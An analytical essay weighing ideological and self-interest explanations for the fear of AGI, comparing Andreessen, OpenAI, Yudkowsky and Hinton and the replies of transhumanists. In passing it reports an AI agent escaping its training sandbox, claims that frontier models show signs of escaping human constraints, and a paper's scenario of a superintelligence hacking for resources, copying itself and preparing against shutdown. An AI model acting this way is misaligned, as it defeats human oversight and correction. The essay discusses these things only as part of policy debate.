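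Grba says leading AI companies often argue that not every developer can be trusted to build AGI safely, so governments should license only prominent firms with strong internal controls. Such a licence would keep out competitors, which is a good reason to be suspicious when a company asks for one. But this explains how companies use the fear, not why Hinton, who left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers, shares it.

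Belsunces Gonçalves tries to connect Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Hinton by calling them "cyberlibertarians", which he defines as free-market fundamentalists who treat democratic government as an obstacle. Yet he acknowledges that Bostrom and Yudkowsky favour centralised approaches to AI safety, and he offers no evidence about Hinton's politics. Grba similarly says that many writers of popular AI speculation share cyberlibertarian ideas, but also accuses Bostrom of proposing totalitarian measures. Either charge might be fair, but the combination is nothing like the politics of Wired.

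"The Californian Ideology" gives the argument from interest some support. Barbrook and Cameron thought that well-paid technical workers wanted to believe the electronic marketplace could solve America's problems "without any sacrifices on their part". Worrying about superintelligence might similarly let a rich engineer care about humanity without paying higher taxes. But the belief that Barbrook and Cameron described was attractive because it was reassuring, so the belief that one's own work may kill one's children needs a different explanation.

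### The slave who doesn't rebel

Another argument is that the fear of rebellious machines is a master's fear of his slaves. This fear has a long literary history. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", from a Czech word for forced labour. In the play, factory-made workers rise up and kill almost everyone. Čapek wrote it in Prague, half a century before the Californian Ideology took shape.

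Barbrook and Cameron supply only half of this argument, the wish for a loyal mechanical slave. A critic has to add that the masters come to fear their mechanical slaves too. That is psychologically plausible, but it doesn't fit the details of the modern fear very well. Slaves revolt because they want freedom and have good reason to hate their masters, whereas the doomers' AI needn't hate anybody. In a line Torres quotes, it kills people because they "are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

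Grba finds the same reasoning in the work of the computer scientist Stuart Russell. But Russell worries about systems that pursue fixed human instructions without regard for anything else people value, which is closer to excessive obedience than to revolt. Grba reads Bostrom as assuming that any intelligent being will want to dominate because humans evolved to do so. But Bostrom's main argument is that power would help an AI achieve almost any goal, so even an AI with a harmless goal might seek it. Even if he is wrong about this, it doesn't follow that he has a slave-owner's fears.

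### Four beliefs and four positions

A simple test compares what people on different sides have said with four beliefs from "The Californian Ideology": that technology is inevitable, that the state should keep out, that markets should set the direction, and that technology will solve social problems. Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" can represent the accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible with little regulation, and Yudkowsky's Time article can represent those calling for a shutdown. Hinton's speech at the Nobel banquet in December 2024 is the best short source for his views, supplemented by interviews.

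OpenAI can serve as an example of the leading companies. In *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, say that competition "drives progress" and call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but they also say that people must make deliberate choices about superintelligence. In *Our principles* (2026), Altman predicts widespread flourishing at a level that is hard to imagine now but warns that it "is not guaranteed".

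In the table, "yes" counts as 1, "partly" as ½ and "no" as 0.

| Belief | Andreessen | OpenAI | Yudkowsky | Hinton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology is inevitable | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| The state should keep out | Yes | No | No | No |
| Markets should set the direction | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Technology will solve social problems | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Total | 3½ | 1 | ½ | 1 |

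Andreessen gets only "partly" for inevitability because he thinks his enemies could slow AI down. Hinton gets the same score because he told the New York Times in 2023 that he consoled himself with the usual excuse that somebody else would have done his work if he hadn't. On markets, he told the BBC in December 2024 that the "invisible hand" would not keep people safe, and that only government regulation could force big companies to do more safety research. In his Nobel speech he said AI's productivity gains would be wonderful if everyone shared them equally, which makes the benefit depend on politics. Yudkowsky gets half a point for technology because he would have liked to exempt AI trained only for biology from his proposed ban.

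Someone else might score a few cells differently, but the gap between Andreessen and the two men who fear AI is too large for that to matter much. Yudkowsky's case is particularly hard for the critics to explain. He came out of the Extropian scene, the most libertarian part of the California that the essay describes, and his fear of AI led him to demand the kind of state power that the Extropians wanted to abolish.

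OpenAI's score is less reliable because the company wrote these texts for the public. Its total is no higher than Hinton's, though he is one of the industry's best-known critics. OpenAI would score higher if its conduct were scored, including how it competes for customers and investors.

If critics dropped the Californian Ideology's beliefs about markets and the state and kept only its faith in technology's enormous power, it would cover both Andreessen and Yudkowsky. But it would also cover Soviet planners, who expected technology to transform society too, so it would no longer be especially Californian.

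### Warnings from outside California

If Silicon Valley's politics produced the fear, it should be rarer among people with different politics and a different history. Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, has very different politics from Wired. In November, Qing Yuan wrote there, in *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026), that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing also warned that during an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, AI could develop goals that people didn't intend and might even threaten human survival. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an extract on Qiushi's website, repeated the warning eleven days later.

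The remedies in Qing Yuan's essay include safety limits that nobody may cross, human control of AI at all times and a larger role for the United Nations. Qing Yuan also complains about unilateral export controls and exclusive clubs of countries that bypass the UN. China's government therefore has its own interests in describing AI as a danger that all countries must manage together, and these differ from the interests of Silicon Valley contractors.

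The British government is also worried. Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement to keep humans in control of AI and warned that it might soon be able to improve itself without human direction ("We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI", UK Prime Minister's Office, 30 November). This is weaker evidence than Qiushi's warning, because losing control of AI would not necessarily mean extinction and British politicians often hear from American AI companies.

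Researchers' opinions are a further check. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. Respondents gave a median probability of 5% that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and 10% when asked about human inability to control advanced AI causing the same outcome. The survey dates from late 2023, so it can't show what researchers think of today's models.

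Loi and colleagues object that surveys of this kind collect personal judgments about unprecedented events, whereas the odds of a coin toss rest on observed frequencies. They are right that 5% is not a measurement of the danger. But opinions are the right data for finding out who holds a belief. Substantial worry among thousands of published researchers makes it harder to attribute the fear to one Californian subculture, although many of them work for Californian companies or read those companies' papers.

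Critics can answer that Californian ideas have spread around the world. Barbrook and Cameron wrote in 1995 that many members of the virtual class in Europe and Asia felt closer to their Californian peers than to other workers at home. There is also some recent evidence. According to AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), warnings by Anthropic researchers drew attention in China in September, two months before Qing Yuan's essay appeared. But AsiaOne adds that Chinese policymakers had already been preparing for some of the same risks.

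Shared vocabulary can't settle whether the Californian Ideology explains this fear, because ideas that sound Californian can come from England. Grba traces the "intelligence explosion" to Jack Good, who worked with Alan Turing as a codebreaker at Bletchley Park and wrote about self-improving machines in the 1960s. In a 1951 lecture in England, 18 years before the raid on People's Park, Turing said that people should expect machines to take control at some stage.

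It would also be strange for the Californian Ideology to have spread this fear to governments, because the ideology is hostile to the state. Barbrook and Cameron called that hostility "rather parochial" and gave the example of Singapore, where the government was building a fibre-optic network and trying to control what people said on it. If Chinese officials learned to fear AI from Californians, they did so without accepting the Californians' politics.

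Better evidence would come from comparing researchers with similar technical knowledge but different exposure to Silicon Valley, measured by where they trained, who funded them and whom they cite. If those with more exposure were more afraid of AI, that would support the critics. If researchers and officials with little exposure became more worried after seeing test results or accidents, that would suggest independent judgment. Silicon Valley's influence and independent judgment can also combine, as when a Chinese official hears of a risk from Anthropic and then asks Chinese engineers to check it.

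### Companies that warn and build

OpenAI has feared AGI for as long as it has been trying to build it. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reports that the fear of losing control of AGI motivated the company's creation in 2015. Its founders thought a nonprofit would be a more trustworthy builder than Google. Later, Altman and OpenAI decided that the safest course was to release AI to many people quickly, so they could get used to it and find its flaws. This course was also the most profitable. Jan Leike, who resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety research in May 2024, said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

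In their November 2026 proposal, Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They want AI companies to agree on limits on how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggest using perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a common measure.

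Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The education technologist Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title as the proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

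Ideology explains this proposal poorly, and self-interest explains it better. A libertarian determinist would oppose shared limits or think them useless, but Altman asked the UN Security Council in September for common standards. A company that wants to keep its position has good reason to ask for rules that bind its rivals, to keep building in the meantime and to leave the expensive details for later.

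Still, self-interest doesn't explain everything. Constantin reports that in September, after an AI agent broke out of its isolated training environment, OpenAI suspended work on its strongest models, "at a real competitive cost" according to the company. Lawyers might have recommended the same thing, so the pause is only modest evidence of sincerity. The proposed limits on capability could also stop the leading company and let its competitors catch up, unlike the licences Grba criticises, which protect the leader. OpenAI also says in *Built for broad benefit* that it doesn't want power concentrated among a few companies, governments or individuals, but this is harder to believe because the proposal doesn't include an outside inspector.

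Some of the strongest accusations of self-interest now come from people who share the fear. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published the *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which says that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In November 2026 it led a campaign against Anthropic. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says the company warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". Its signatories include Nate Soares, president of the institute that Yudkowsky founded, and Guillaume Verdon, who promotes accelerationism online as Beff Jezos.

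The campaigners timed this deliberately. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86*, the Center's newsletter, that Anthropic sold shares to the public the next day, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. With that much money involved, it is reasonable to ask whether Anthropic's warnings help its business. But its critics have interests too. Hendrycks, the Center's director, has advised Anthropic's competitor xAI, and xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin signed the statement.

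The statement makes it hard to treat fear of extinction as industry propaganda, because people who hold the fear are using it against a leading company just before its share sale. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) takes a sensible middle position, arguing that governments should take Anthropic's warning seriously without letting it become a pretext for entrenching American labs.

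A company may also keep building AGI without being driven by greed or the Californian Ideology. It may sincerely fear AGI but believe that its rivals will build it anyway, so stopping alone would achieve nothing. Altman and Brockman make a version of this argument when they say that shared rules are necessary so that cautious companies don't fall behind. This motive is very hard to distinguish from self-interest while the company is free to keep building, since both lead to the same conduct. They would lead to different conduct if governments offered OpenAI and its rivals a binding limit below the level of their best models, with outside inspectors and large fines. A company trapped in a race it feared should accept, while one that mainly wanted to win should find reasons to refuse.

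## What do the people it targets reply?

Most published replies are to Gebru and Torres. Their acronym, TESCREAL, covers movements that still have members, many of whom resent the label. The main replies to Barbrook and Cameron came in 1996, from Louis Rossetto and others defending Wired. Some of the recent replies are also relevant to the 1995 essay, because both theories attribute a common outlook to a large and quarrelsome group.

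### Common premises, different beliefs

Ozy Brennan (2024), in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, grants that the acronym TESCREAL can help a newcomer. Yudkowsky wants AI research stopped and Andreessen thinks delay kills people, but both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will do much to determine the future, and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats. A medieval peasant would notice that both parties believe in elections, free criticism of rulers and equal laws, and might not understand what they disagree about.

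But people can share the premises of a debate without sharing the same beliefs. An effective altruist, for example, can accept the case for worrying about AI without wanting anyone to become posthuman. Brennan complains that Torres treats people who hold one of the seven beliefs as if they held them all.

Surveys partly support Brennan. In the *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, effective altruists rated two very different causes highest, AI risks and global health and poverty. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* reports that in early 2025, 43% of surveyed readers of Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular with Rationalists, were somewhat or extremely worried about existential risk from AI, while 35% were not very worried or not worried at all. That is a lot of disagreement about the bundle's central fear, though the blog's readers aren't necessarily Rationalists, and some of the unworried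 may be accelerationists who want the posthuman future and expect it to go well.

Torres denies having said that all these people agree. Torres doesn't count effective altruists who care only about poverty or animals as "TESCREALists", only those who hold a "posthuman eschatology", the belief that people ought to create one or more posthuman species. By this test Yudkowsky is close to the accelerationist Guillaume Verdon, since both want posthuman successors to colonise space. They differ mainly over whether AI must first learn to share human values, the kind of quarrel Torres calls the narcissism of small differences.

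This answer makes the theory easier to defend but narrows its claim. If people count as TESCREALists only when they want a posthuman future, they agree about that future by definition. It would still take evidence to show how many of the people building AGI meet the definition. Torres says that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist, and one sceptical reader guessed that fewer than a fifth of tech employees are, but neither cites a survey. Yudkowsky and Verdon want similar utopias, but they disagree about whether to shut the industry down, which is the question a legislator would have to decide.

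Brennan's distinction is a weaker objection to "The Californian Ideology", because the essay presents technological determinism as a premise shared by people who disagree with each other. It applies only where Barbrook and Cameron say that the same people believed in both the gift economy and the electronic marketplace.

Brennan also disputes that longtermist philosophy explains what longtermists do. Torres worries that people who value trillions of future lives will sacrifice the living. Brennan replies that moral philosophers of every kind discuss repugnant thought experiments, and that effective altruists talk about "getting off the crazy train", meaning they stop following an argument when its conclusions become monstrous. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that climate change will cause extinction at one in a thousand, which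 by longtermist reasoning would be a reason to consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes. Longtermists don't campaign for one because they think other threats, such as AI, are more likely to kill everybody.

If that is right, a longtermist who changed their mind about the probabilities would also change their priorities, without changing their ideology. A critic can answer that ideology influences which probabilities people find plausible. Nobody has observed how AI could cause extinction, so there is plenty of room for such influence.

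Brennan is less fair in accusing Torres of "a complete rejection of technological progress". Brennan's evidence is an earlier article in which Torres proposed to slow or completely halt innovation. But in an October 2023 interview, *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?* (R.U. Sirius, 2023), Sirius asked whether the backlash against technology might go too far, and Torres defended "good technology", including advanced devices for people who can't walk. Torres objected to the large corporations and the risks that come with them. Even if Torres did reject all technological progress, Torres could still be right about why people build AGI.

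### The transhumanists left out of the story

James Hughes, a sociologist who runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), and Eli Sennesh, a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt University, dispute the critics' history. In "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL" (2023), they argue that each philosophy in the TESCREAL bundle has a progressive wing that the critics ignore. They share some of the critics' objections to the ideas and to the billionaires who promote them, but they want the left to have its own vision of the future. They returned to the subject on Bungacast's podcast *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025), where the topics included "the limits of bourgeois futurism", so they evidently don't object to class analysis itself.

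Their charge of conspiracy theory is weak, because Gebru and Torres's argument doesn't depend on a secret plot. The funding and overlapping memberships are largely on the public record. The charge of selective history is much stronger, and Hughes is well placed to make it. He has belonged to the Democratic Socialists of America since 1980 and used to run the World Transhumanist Association. But in IEET's history of transhumanist politics, he had called much of the movement's early politics "the product of elitist, male, American libertarianism". He accepts that the description once fit much of the movement, but objects that it is now out of date.

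Sirius makes a similar objection from inside the culture that Barbrook and Cameron attacked. He edited Mondo 2000, a cyberpunk magazine that their essay mentions, and later h+, a transhumanist magazine. When he took the h+ job, around 2007, he warned the people who hired him that he was "a leftist with a libertarian streak". One said he was too, and another wasn't even sure about the libertarian streak. Sirius found that many members of the organisation considered themselves ordinary liberals.

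He has his own criticisms of the movement. He told Torres that some of the talk about trillions of digital people sounded like stoned students who had never stopped brainstorming, and that a LessWrong member who approached him at a conference on the Singularity had reminded him of a cult. But he hadn't come across the idea of sacrificing the living to imaginary future people while he edited h+, when transhumanists talked mostly about life extension and other enhancements. Torres agreed, and said that early transhumanists cared mainly about their own chances of living forever. If so, the bundle did not simply inherit longtermism from the Extropians.

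Torres also accepted that left-wing transhumanists exist, but said that Hughes has had little influence compared with Bostrom. Torres explained that "TESCREALism" is supposed to "gesture at the worst aspects" of these movements, which are now also their most influential. This is a reasonable way to study power but a poor way to define a movement, since anyone can make a movement look sinister by counting only its worst members. It also doesn't explain how those members became so influential. Sirius thinks that Thiel and Musk attracted people with similar politics when they took up transhumanist ideas. On that account, wealthy backers shaped the ideas at least as much as the ideas guided how they used their money, which is closer to Barbrook's view than to Torres's.

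Torres also conceded in the same interview that both the bundle and the profit motive drive the race to AGI. Microsoft and Google expected to make billions of dollars from language models. Torres relied on the bundle mainly to explain why DeepMind existed in the first place.

The interview also contains some unexpected support for "The Californian Ideology". Torres was once a transhumanist, and said that a main reason was the belief that the technologies were inevitable. Since they couldn't be stopped, it seemed better to join the transhumanists and help the project go well. Technological determinism thus drew in someone who later became a critic, much as Barbrook and Cameron said it drew in radicals. Torres's account is only one person's recollection, but few others show how this happens to an individual. Torres has since suggested that a deeper history of the bundle would trace parts of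 it back to the Californian Ideology, but has not published one.

Max More, who co-founded the Extropians' magazine, complained about his critics before the acronym existed. In *H+: True Transhumanism*, published by Metanexus, he told the philosopher Don Ihde that many of Ihde's comments were about "transhumanists who barely exist (if at all)". More was not responding to either theory, and the same defence would not work well against Barbrook and Cameron's charge of libertarianism, because the first issue of his magazine listed libertarian politics among its subjects.

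### Where a belief comes from and whether it is true

A third objection is that both theories commit the genetic fallacy, which is judging a belief true or false because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of the ring structure of benzene while dreaming of a snake biting its tail. Dreams are a bad source of chemistry, but benzene does have a ring structure. Likewise, AGI could be dangerous even if the Extropians started the fear of it for foolish reasons.

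Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) argue in *Views on AI aren't binary* that whole fields of research can have objectionable origins and still develop in valuable directions. They borrow the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between a concept, such as justice, and the conceptions people have of it. AI safety is a concept, and the view that AGI has a special place in human history belongs to one conception of it. A critic can reject that view without giving up on making AI safe.

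The critics' ideas have a history too. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the effective altruists' forum, traces Gebru and Torres's own rhetoric to twentieth-century theological arguments about determinism and the Christian millennium. Arguments from ancestry could therefore be used against both the doomers and their critics, without teaching anyone anything about AI.

A better argument for critics is that a belief deserves extra scrutiny when it serves the interests of the people who hold it. Bristow and colleagues say that talk of existential risk helps technology companies recruit, and other critics say it brings them investment and favourable rules. Companies would get these benefits whether or not the risk was real, so their warnings are weak evidence that it is.

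Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much self-interest can weaken a warning. Suppose someone puts the chance of an AGI catastrophe at 10% and then hears an AI executive warn of one. If the executive would give the warning with a probability of 90% if the danger were real and 80% if it weren't, the estimate should rise only to about 11%. If the warning came instead from a researcher with nothing to gain, who would give it with a probability of 60% if the danger were real and 20% if it weren't, the estimate should rise to 25%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how self-interest makes testimony less informative. It doesn't turn a warning into evidence of safety, unless the executive would be *more* likely to give it when there was no danger. The same reasoning applies to investors who promise that AI will save lives.

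The discount applies to testimony, which the listener has to take on trust, but not to an argument the listener can check. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct three popular arguments against focusing on existential risk and ask what each would have to prove. Their paper is a good example because Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development.

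One objection is that talk of AI causing extinction distracts from present harms. Defenders of this objection would have to show that such talk causes investment, lets executives dominate policy debates or diverts legislators, and that these effects take attention away from problems such as bias. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for this, and think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment. Even if the objection were right, it wouldn't settle whether AI could kill everyone, because a real danger can also distract people from other problems.

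Another argument, based on human frailty, is that AI threatens humanity only when people are careless, ignorant or malicious, so correcting those failings would be enough. A defender would have to show that every route to catastrophe depends on such a failing. Swoboda and colleagues point out that this becomes true if every unwise decision counts as a failing, but it is then true of all technology and gives no guidance on what to do about AI. Finding out which failings matter might also require studying the doomsday scenarios that defenders of the argument say can be neglected.

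The last argument is that people will have several chances to intervene. They can refuse to build a superintelligence, deny it resources, keep it away from weapons or switch it off. Swoboda and colleagues doubt the later chances, because a superintelligence could hack its way to resources, copy itself and prepare for a shutdown. Refusing to build one is more promising, but people would have to recognise a dangerous system before finishing it, and rival companies would have to agree to stop. None of the leading companies joined the pause proposed in the 2023 letter.

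The doomers' answer about the later chances is not decisive, because it defines superintelligence as far better than people in virtually every domain, including persuasion and planning. A sceptic may doubt that anyone will build such a system, or that it could so easily turn those abilities into power. A direct rebuttal would have to argue for that doubt, and the argument would not depend on the history of the Extropians.

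Barbrook and Cameron mostly avoided the genetic fallacy, because they disputed the free-market history of the internet before explaining why that history appealed to people. Anyone who extends their essay to the fear of AGI also needs to dispute the case for that fear first, for example with Torres's attack on the doomers' account of extinction.

### Are they libertarians?

Two polls of the World Transhumanist Association's members, reported in *Politics of the WTA* (Hughes 2006), give some support to Sirius's memory of liberal transhumanists. Libertarians of various kinds made up 23% in 2003 and 22% in 2005, counting "European liberals", who were about a third of the 2005 group. Left-wing labels, from American liberal to communist, totalled 35% and then 38%. Hughes published the figures to rebut the charge that the association was socialist, but they are at least as good evidence against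 the charge that it was libertarian.

His later surveys lean further left, but they are less useful because a survey from a left-wing transhumanist's institute is likely to attract many left-wing transhumanists. In 2013, more than 400 people answered a survey by IEET, and 48% called themselves "technoprogressive", a label that originated as a criticism of libertarian transhumanism. Respondents could choose several labels, and 69% of the technoprogressives also chose a liberal or social democratic one, while 14% chose a right-libertarian one. *What Do Technoprogressives Believe in 2017?* (Hughes, 2017) reported that the technoprogressive share had risen to 54% and that a quarter of technoprogressives were democratic socialists.

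According to IEET's *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism*, 58% of the radical leftists in its survey supported singularitarianism, compared with 45% of everyone else. Hughes suggests that revolutionaries have long been drawn to the idea of a sudden break leading to a new social order. People can evidently expect the Singularity without any faith in markets, which counts against an explanation based on the Californian Ideology. It counts less against Gebru and Torres's account, although Torres regards a libertarian kind of transhumanism as the core of the TESCREAL bundle.

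The Rationalists fit the essay better. In LessWrong's *2022 Survey Results*, 165 people answered a question about politics. Libertarians were the largest group, at 34%, followed by liberals (27%), social democrats (16%) and socialists (7%). The last three groups together made up half the sample, so libertarianism is common among Rationalists but not the majority view. Effective altruists are much further left. In their community's survey, 70% leaned left, 4.5% leaned right and 7.3% were libertarians.

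None of these surveys concerns people who run technology companies. "Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites" (2019), by David Broockman, Gregory Ferenstein and Neil Malhotra, came closer by surveying technology entrepreneurs. The entrepreneurs were liberal on redistribution and social issues but conservative on regulation, a combination that is rare among other American economic elites. Their support for redistribution counts against Barbrook and Cameron's financial explanation, which assumes that the industry wants to resist higher taxes. But their conservatism on regulation fits Barbrook and Cameron's claim that these people resent interference with their work.

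Labels such as "socialist" and "libertarian" may also fail to capture technological determinism, the belief that matters most to the essay. Many of Hughes's respondents called themselves "upwingers", including 32% of the technoprogressives in 2017. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* describes "up wing" thought as an attempt to escape political and ethical conflict through technology, above all by increasing intelligence, and argues that it is now highly influential in Big Tech and the US government. Someone who chooses both "democratic socialist" and "upwinger" has rejected the Californian Ideology's economics but may have kept its determinism. A better survey would include a question about whether society can choose which technologies to build.

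Surveys of stated views can refute the claim that everyone in these movements is a libertarian, but they can't show whose interests a belief serves. A left-wing engineer with shares in an AI company profits from weak regulation however they vote. Surveys also don't weight people by influence. Hughes's 2013 survey counts all 400 respondents equally, but Thiel's early investment in DeepMind did more for AGI than any of their answers.
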